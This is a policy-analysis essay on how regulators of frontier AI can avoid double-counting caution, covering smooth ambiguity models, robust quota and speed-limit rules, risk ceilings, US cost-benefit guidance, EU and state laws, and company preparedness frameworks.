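Traeger separates three attitudes: dislike of risk, dislike of ambiguity, and a preference for steady consumption over time. He criticises the original smooth model for treating the dislike of ordinary risk as the same thing as the preference for steady consumption, although the dislike of risk is usually stronger. A model that allows extra aversion only where probabilities are subjective can therefore exaggerate the difference between risk and ambiguity. So a formal model prevents a regulator from double counting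 only if it represents each of her attitudes separately.

Epstein doubts that even the smooth model separates beliefs from attitudes. He imagines an urn whose mix of colours depends on a ball drawn from another urn. In one scenario, 60 balls in the other urn carry one of two labels in unknown proportions. In a second, the bettor also knows that at least 20 balls carry each label. A bet on one of the uncertain colours seems less ambiguous in the second scenario, so it should be worth more. But to reproduce that choice, along with some other natural ones, the smooth model has to change φ, which represents the bettor's attitude to ambiguity, and keep her beliefs the same, even though only her information has changed.

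Epstein's argument relies on how people would bet both on which probability is correct and on the final draw. The model's creators reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that his examples pose no problem for the separation. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) offer a foundation that starts from ordinary choices and doesn't need bets on which probability is correct. They study the special case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probability. This assumption suits a process that repeats many times better than a single release of an AI system, after which nobody may ever learn which adviser was right.

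The defence therefore succeeds in principle, because severity and ambiguity are different considerations and a regulator isn't wrong merely to count both. But in all five routes, someone puts a consideration in the wrong place or in two places, and a model with separate symbols can't prevent that.

### When there is no pooled credence

The effective-weight formula divides by the pooled credence, so it assumes the regulator has one. Gilboa and colleagues argue that evidence can be too thin to support any single number. A regulator who accepts this can reply that she has added no second layer of caution, because she never had an average of 0.47% to depart from. In her view, acting on the 1% estimate is how she uses the probabilities she has.

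The choice of pooling rule gives her reply some support. If she took the geometric mean of the estimates, 0.31%, the same worst-case decision would have an effective weight of 9.7 instead of 6.4, even though she would be no more cautious. If every benchmark is arbitrary, then the claim that she has exceeded one by a particular factor is arbitrary too.

However, thin evidence doesn't by itself favour the highest estimate over the lowest, and she can't use the size of the catastrophe to justify choosing the highest if she has already tripled its weight. She also doesn't need an exact pooled credence to see that the worst-case rule adds caution. Whenever the pooled credence is low enough for her to permit the system, acting on 1% instead raises the expected loss by at least half.

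### Correcting a known bias

A regulator who corrects for developers' known optimism is adjusting a probability, not showing ambiguity aversion. Such corrections can also lower a risk estimate if there is a record of exaggerated warnings, whereas ambiguity aversion about a system's danger can only make the system look worse.

Suppose all three advisers relied on the developer's tests, and the regulator knows that these tests reveal only half the danger. Doubling every estimate gives an average of 0.93% and an expected loss of 28 units, so she restricts the system without any premium for ambiguity. But if some advisers had already corrected for the tests' limits, doubling their estimates would count the same correction twice.

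But the most worried adviser's estimate may be high because she distrusted the tests and had already doubled her figure. In that case, the regulator should double only the other two estimates, which gives 0.2%, 0.6% and 1%. The average is then 0.6% and the expected loss is 18 units, so the regulator permits the system. The decision depends on whether that adviser has already allowed for the developer's optimism, and the regulator can find out by asking her.

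### When ambiguity aversion changes the decision

Double counting matters most when it changes what the regulator does. Under maxmin expected utility, ambiguity aversion can change the decision only if the probability threshold lies between the pooled credence and the highest credence. With a cost of 20 units, the threshold falls in that range when the severity weight is between 2 and about 4.3.

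| Case | Choice on the average credence | Choice on the highest credence | Effect of ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, cost of 20 | Permit | Permit | None |
| k = 3, cost of 10 | Restrict | Restrict | None |
| k = 5, cost of 20 | Restrict | Restrict | None |
| k = 3, cost of 20 | Permit | Restrict | Decisive |

When ambiguity aversion wouldn't change the decision, the regulator doesn't need to settle the philosophical dispute about it. She should still avoid citing the worst case as a reason, because people may later expect her to decide by the worst case when doing so would change the outcome. A regulator who restricts a system at k = 5 can say that the average credence and the severity of the harm were enough to justify the restriction.

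When extra conservatism decides the outcome, whether it counts the same caution twice depends on the official's reason for it. Suppose two officials both restrict the system in the running example. One explains that her agency makes errors it can't yet measure or correct, and that these errors matter most when experts disagree. She therefore adds a fixed premium for disagreement, which she set before she saw this application and which comes to at least 6 units here. People may think the premium is too large, but it doesn't repeat caution already included elsewhere in her calculation.

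The other official adopts the highest estimate because a catastrophe would be enormous and permanent. These are serious considerations, but the harm and the severity weight already include them, and on that basis she would have permitted the system. If she thinks a weight of 3 understates how bad the catastrophe would be, she should argue for 4.3 or more and apply the same weight to other catastrophes.

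Suppose the advisers later share their evidence and all settle on 0.47%. The official who added a premium for disagreement should now lift the restriction. The other official's reasons would not change, because the catastrophe would be as large and as permanent as before.

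## Worst-case guarantees and layers of precaution in AI regulation

A regulator may also plan for the worst because the developer knows more than she does. Even if she assigns a single probability to the danger, and so faces no ambiguity about it, she may still not know what the developer's private tests show or how much the developer cares about harm to the public. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for rules that protect her regardless of what the developer knows or values.

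### A quota that holds whatever the developer learns

In their model, a new technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the regulator and the developer start with the same credence that it is harmful. The developer then scales the technology up, for example by training larger models, and may learn things along the way that the regulator doesn't see. Each step is irreversible. At any credence, the developer wants to scale up at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because it keeps more of the profit or bears less of the harm.

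Koh and Sanguanmoo imagine an adversary who chooses what the developer learns, and when, to hurt the regulator as much as possible. But the developer's possible later credences must average out to its initial credence, so the adversary can't change the overall probability of harm, which the regulator treats as an ordinary expectation.

Suppose the regulator permits the system in the running example at the average credence of 0.47%, which gives her an expected loss of 14 units. The developer would collect all 20 units of benefit but bear only 100 of the 3,000 units of weighted harm, so it would cancel the release only if its own credence rose above 20%. A private test has a 1% chance of raising that credence to 25%, and otherwise lowers it to 0.22%. The developer cancels after the bad result, and the regulator's expected loss falls to about 6.7 units. If the bad result raised the credence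 only to 10%, the developer would still release the system and her expected loss would stay at 14. No test can raise her expected loss above 14, because any result that would make the developer cancel would also have made her refuse permission.

A problem arises when the developer can go on to build a larger version. Suppose that version would bring another 10 units of benefit but raise the weighted harm from 3,000 units to 10,000. At the average credence, the extra expected harm is about 33 units, so the regulator wants the developer to stop. A tax of 9 units on the larger version would be just enough to deter a developer that had learned nothing. But if a test lowered the developer's credence to 0.4%, it would pay the tax and continue, although the regulator, with the same information, would still expect 28 units of extra harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism.

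The rule with the best guarantee in their model is a fixed fee combined with a hard quota. The developer pays the fee before it starts, faces no further charge below the quota, and may not go beyond it. The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain if it learned nothing. Private information can only make the licence more valuable, so the developer is always willing to pay. Unlike a charge on each further step, which could make the developer stop for the wrong reasons, a flat fee leaves it free to respond to bad news. Because the fee passes the developer's expected gain to the regulator, the regulator sets the quota where their combined expected payoff is highest. Under this rule, the worst thing the adversary can do is teach the developer nothing.

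Rules without a quota can do much worse. For a wide class of them, the regulator does worst when the developer learns from the absence of disasters. The developer learns nothing at first, and then bad news becomes just likely enough that its absence at each stage gives the developer sufficient reason to continue. When harms are rare and enormous, this kind of learning is quite realistic, and the regulator's expected loss can grow without limit as the technology scales up.

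Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules but within fixed limits. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up sandboxes for financial technology, and Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to create them for AI. The comparison supports the limits more than the relaxed rules, because few sandboxes charge a fee that takes the developer's whole expected gain, and without that revenue the regulator would want a lower quota.

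### A speed limit that later regulators would keep

In the 2024 model, the developer learns only by scaling up. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning by waiting, since some side effects of a technology appear only with time. The regulator now learns too, but the developer always knows at least as much as she does. The adversary chooses what else the developer knows and what it wants, provided the developer is at least as keen on risky development as the regulator.

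Here the best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the developer may scale the technology by each date. The cap rises as time passes and evidence arrives, and the developer pays nothing below it. The regulator finds the cap by working out how fast she would scale the technology if she ran it herself, using her own credence and whatever she expects to learn.

The proof starts from the case in which the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, no rule can give her a better outcome than running the technology herself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees that much. If the developer goes as fast as the limit allows, the result is the same as if she were in charge. If it goes more slowly, it must have found waiting worthwhile, and waiting is worth at least as much to her because she is less keen on risky development.

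Koh and Sanguanmoo also ask whether the regulator would stick to her rule. They call a rule time-consistent if, at every later point, no replacement would do at least as well against every kind of developer and better against some. A rule can fail this test if the developer speeds up or holds back to influence the next rule, or if the regulator learns that the kind of developer she had guarded against doesn't exist. It can also fail if she loses her reason to enforce it once the technology has advanced.

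With a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is the only rule that is both time-consistent and robust to the developer's knowledge and preferences. Any other rule with the same guarantee must set the same caps and let the developer reach them without a net charge, so it could differ only in payments along the way, such as a charge for stopping early that disappears at the cap. Once development was under way, the regulator would want to remove that charge, because without it a developer with bad news would stop sooner, and the regulator would lose nothing in the other cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards from the last period and eliminate every such payment, which leaves only the cap.

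An ambiguity-averse regulator can reverse her plan when she learns something new, as the bettor does with the three-colour urn. The regulator in this model doesn't, because she has a single credence about the danger and updates it by Bayes' rule. Later officials who share her values and starting credence would therefore follow her plan for the speed limit without a law to bind them. But a new government that thought the danger ten times smaller would want to raise the limit.

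### The worst case does not cover the danger itself

Neither model determines which adviser the regulator should believe. Her cap allows the system in the running example if she starts from the average credence of 0.47%, but not if she starts from her most worried adviser's 1%. The guarantee against the developer's private knowledge is equally good in both cases, but it applies to an expected payoff that depends on the credence she started from.

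Koh and Sanguanmoo admit "some tension" in maximising expected utility over what the regulator will learn while assuming the worst about what the developer might learn. One practical defence is that nobody knows how to calculate the best rule for every possible way of learning, while a quota is simple and avoids the largest losses. This supports caution as a habit, and the argument is stronger here than it was for the probability of catastrophe because the guarantee rests on a proof about how developers respond to rules.

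The double-counting test is whether a reason for caution would still apply if the advisers agreed. This one would, because even if all three said 0.47%, the developer would still know more than the regulator and bear less of the harm. The regulator would therefore still want the quota. It addresses a conflict of interest, so she can't cite it as a response to expert disagreement.

The regulator could still count the developer's secrecy twice. If her advisers relied on test results that the developer selected, she should raise their estimates before she sets the quota. But if she raises them merely because the developer may know something she doesn't, she is adding a second precaution against something the quota already covers.

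### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for development

Proposals made in 2026 to slow AI down often promise to limit both danger and delay. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level arrive. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

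Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the four options that the AI Futures Project considers. A government could order a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It could set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. It could make companies do their AI research with models at least nine months old. Or it could cap the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging compliance.

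Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies the risk cap together with a deadline, under which no stage of development may arrive more than a year late. The deadline represents the danger of losing the lead to a rival. Whether a government can meet both limits depends on how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan therefore requires both limits to hold at every level of safety research productivity that the regulator can't rule out. The lowest of these levels is the productivity bound.

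The model expresses danger as a hazard, a rate at which catastrophe arrives. A constant hazard of h a month gives a probability of 1 − e^(−h) over that month. Let H be the final model's hazard without any safety research, C the ceiling, m the fastest possible monthly learning at Gan's central estimate of productivity, and a the true productivity relative to that estimate. Safety research then needs at least

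ln(H/C) / (a × m)

months to bring the final model under the ceiling. In Gan's main scenario H is 2.82, C is 0.0492 and m is about 0.236, so the minimum is 17.2 months when a is 1. Development would take 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If productivity could be below 57% of the central estimate (17.2/30), no policy can guarantee both promises.

Meeting that condition isn't enough, because building the models also takes computing power. Gan finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate. For the first year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and put the rest into safety. If productivity is exactly 69% of the estimate, this policy leaves an 8% probability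 of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

The 75% applies at the central estimate of productivity, but the 8% applies at the lower bound. At the central estimate, the policy would leave only 2%. The 13% is an average over five years, and customers receive nothing for the first two and a half. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months anyway, but a company with no customers would struggle to pay for it.

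The scenario also depends on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 75% probability, the 18 months, the one year a rival would need to catch up if the leading companies stopped, and an estimate that a strict safety regime would cut the probability to 40%. To derive the productivity of safety research from the 40% figure, Gan also assumes that the regime is equivalent to a year's pause. A lower starting probability wouldn't change the productivity bounds, because Gan scales the ceiling down with it, but it would change how much the policy improves safety.

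Accepting a 13% loss of services to cut the probability of catastrophe by 67 percentage points makes sense if the catastrophe is at least a fifth as bad as losing all AI services for five years. If the probability at full speed were 5%, close to the median in some surveys of AI researchers, the same policy would cut it to about 0.3%. The catastrophe would then have to be nearly three times as bad as losing the services for the trade to make sense. The catastrophe in Gan's scenario is a permanent loss of human control over AI, so most people who believed the scenario would accept either trade on expected losses alone.

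The worst case in this model concerns only the productivity of safety research. Gan treats the hazard of each unprotected model as known, although experts disagree far more about hazards than about productivity. A regulator might double the hazards to be safe, which would raise the productivity that Gan's policy needs from 69% of the central estimate to about 79%. This would be double counting only if her analysis already allowed for error in the hazards, as it would if the assessors had reported upper bounds.

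The severity of a catastrophe hardly affects the level of the ceiling. Gan set the level so that meeting it would use up exactly the year of delay that the deadline allows, rather than by asking how much risk society should accept. The ceiling limits the combined hazard from three companies, which works out to about 1.6% a month each. If the combined hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the probability of a catastrophe would be 77%. The probability under the policy is much lower only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator who wanted to limit the total risk would do better to set a risk budget for the whole period.

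Rules that set minimum shares of computing power fix the schedule but let the danger vary. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's version of these rules would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer operating dangerous models. A risk ceiling limits the danger but makes the length of the delay uncertain. If safety research were half as productive as estimated, Gan's simulated ceiling would delay development by 25 months instead of 12. The regulator has to decide in advance whether she would rather accept more danger or a longer delay if safety research falls short.

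### Cost-benefit analysis in the United States

US federal agencies writing major regulations follow Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. They don't usually choose between formal worst-case rules. Under the 2003 version, an agency that can't assign probabilities should describe several plausible scenarios, include any evidence about which is most likely, and consider more research before it acts. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, criticizes that version for not explaining how to construct the scenarios or how to use them.

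The office's November 2023 revision of the circular lowered the standard discount rate, which gives future harms more weight, and left more room for risk aversion. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 text. Under that text, an agency may take unknown probabilities seriously but has no rule for acting on them, so any extra caution depends on the official who reads the scenarios.

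Farber's essay is one of two that the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, published in September 2022 on how to improve the guidance. He recommends the α-maxmin rule. An official using it would have to answer only three questions: what is the best case worth considering, what is the worst, and how pessimistic should we be? Farber likes that politicians and the public can understand these questions, and that the questions leave the value judgement to elected or appointed officials instead of hiding it in a technical analysis.

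He also gives a reason for ambiguity aversion that doesn't apply to Ellsberg's urns. A bettor knows that the urn holds only red and black balls, but when two models of a real danger disagree completely, the actual process may be unlike either of them. That possibility widens the range of estimates in both directions, so it favours caution only if the omitted possibilities are mostly bad.

Choosing the weight α can count severity a second time. Farber first converts each model's results into expected utilities, using the official's aversion to risk, so these already reflect how bad a catastrophe would be. But he also quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who says that concern about "the magnitude of associated threats" would influence the weight on the worst case, as would pessimism and hunches about which estimate is right. In the running example, the regulator has already tripled the harm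 because a catastrophe would be enormous. At α = 0.5, permitting the system counts as a loss of 16.5 units, and she permits it. If she then raises α to 0.7 for the same reason, the loss becomes 21.9 and she restricts it.

Farber's essay also describes Sunstein's attempt to build a precautionary principle for catastrophes. Its mildest version only requires regulators to consider very unlikely disasters. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, on the grounds that people sensibly buy insurance against the worst harms. The size of the margin depends on its cost. People insure against harms because they are severe, and doing so makes sense even when everyone knows the probabilities. An agency that justified its margin this way would have to leave the same risk aversion out of its utilities to avoid counting it twice.

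Phillips-Robins (2022) takes the opposite side in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, arguing, like AI Impacts, that officials can't avoid betting on extreme risks, so agencies should quantify those risks. But we can't tell from a bet whether an official has a single credence or a range of them.

His practical objection to the precautionary principle is stronger. Suppose an official wants to prevent the worst possible pandemic. Every available policy leaves some chance of it, so she can't use maximin to choose a policy or decide how much to spend. Most safety rules for AI also leave some chance of the worst outcome, so maximin can't be used to choose among them either.

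Phillips-Robins doesn't fully trust numerical estimates. When a result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, he wants agencies to support it with a plausible argument in words. He also points out that analysts should often doubt an estimate because it is astonishing. A claim that a programme will save billions of lives itself suggests an error, and in some statistical models the expected benefit falls as the claimed benefit rises.

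This advice can lead to double counting in the less cautious direction. Suppose an agency's analysts have already cut an estimate of AI risk from 1% to 0.3% because the original looked too dramatic. If senior officials then discount the estimate again because the catastrophe is speculative, they apply the same scepticism twice. An agency needs a record of its analysts' adjustments, whether they make the decision more or less cautious.

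Phillips-Robins also proposes that agencies report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, including experts' estimates and the uncertainty around them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) also want governments to prepare for later decisions. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it well if the need becomes clear. The case for this approach is its option value, which depends on the warning arriving in time for governments to act before anyone releases a system that nobody can recall.

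### Precaution in European and state law

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases environmental policy on the precautionary principle, and European courts and agencies have applied it more widely. In its 2000 *Communication on the precautionary principle*, the European Commission said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures, based on an examination of costs and benefits, and reviewed as the science develops. The Commission also warned officials not to confuse the principle with the caution that scientists apply when they assess data. This warning is close to a legal rule against double counting caution, because it leaves the safety margin to the officials who make the decision.

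The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, much like p × L. As a shortcut, it presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer can try to rebut this presumption. The Act therefore accounts for uncertain evidence through the burden of proof, and for severity through the kinds of harm that count as systemic. It counts neither twice at this stage, though a developer's own risk assessment could still add safety margins that a regulator fails to notice.

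American states have written the severity of harm directly into their laws on frontier AI.

| Law | Harm that counts as catastrophic or critical |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage |
| California's SB 53, in force since 2026 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage |

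New York's governor later agreed to changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. In all three texts, severity is a yes-or-no test. California's law gives no more weight to an accident that kills a billion people than to one that kills 60, because both pass its threshold. SB 53 also gives no numerical probability. It covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", and officials and courts will have to interpret what evidence meets that standard.

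A regulator could count severity twice, first in deciding whether the harm is large enough and again in deciding whether its probability is high enough to be material. Almost any story about human extinction would then qualify. To avoid this, she could ask whether the same evidence of probability would be enough for an accident only just above the severity threshold.

A mistake has limited consequences because these laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, while SB 53 and the EU's code of practice vary the deadline with severity. It also finds that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power.

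Modest duties can be justified without an ambiguity premium. In the running example, a reporting rule that imposed costs of 1 unit would be worthwhile at the average credence if it reduced the danger by more than about 7%. Even at the least worried adviser's estimate, a reduction of just over a third would be enough.

### When a company cannot rule out a danger

AI companies have explicitly taken precautions on the basis of uncertain evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, including "High" and "Critical", and attaches safeguards to them. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Anthropic had similarly applied stricter protections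 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that the model needed them.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as "Critical", the first of its models to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The classification led to safeguards and limited access rather than a ban. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers but reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

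Treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise resembles maxmin expected utility, with the possible capability levels in place of the advisers' estimates. But a company can reach the same decision without ambiguity aversion. Suppose safeguards cost 2 units. If the model has reached the higher capability level, the expected loss from releasing it is 30 units, and safeguards would prevent 80% of that, or 24 units. At the lower level, they achieve nothing. The safeguards are then worth their cost if the chance of the higher level is more than 2/24, or about 8%. A company that says it "cannot rule out" the higher level may mean only that it thinks the chance is above 8%.

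The phrase "cannot rule out" does not specify how likely the higher level must be, and the right threshold depends on what the classification triggers. If a ban cost 20 units and prevented the whole expected loss of 30 at the higher level, and a release at the lower level carried no danger, the chance of the higher level would have to exceed two thirds to justify the ban. A company or regulator that applied the same "cannot rule out" standard to safeguards and bans would be either careless about safeguards or far too quick to ban.

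The company considers severity when it defines its levels and uncertain evidence when it classifies a model, and it can add a safety margin at both steps. It might set the "Critical" threshold below the capability that worries it, because tests can miss things, and then treat a model as "Critical" whenever the tests can't rule out that level. Testers may add a third margin if they report the most that a model could do with expert help and no safeguards. Such a test is a good way to find out what the model can do, but its result is an upper bound on the danger from the version that customers will use.
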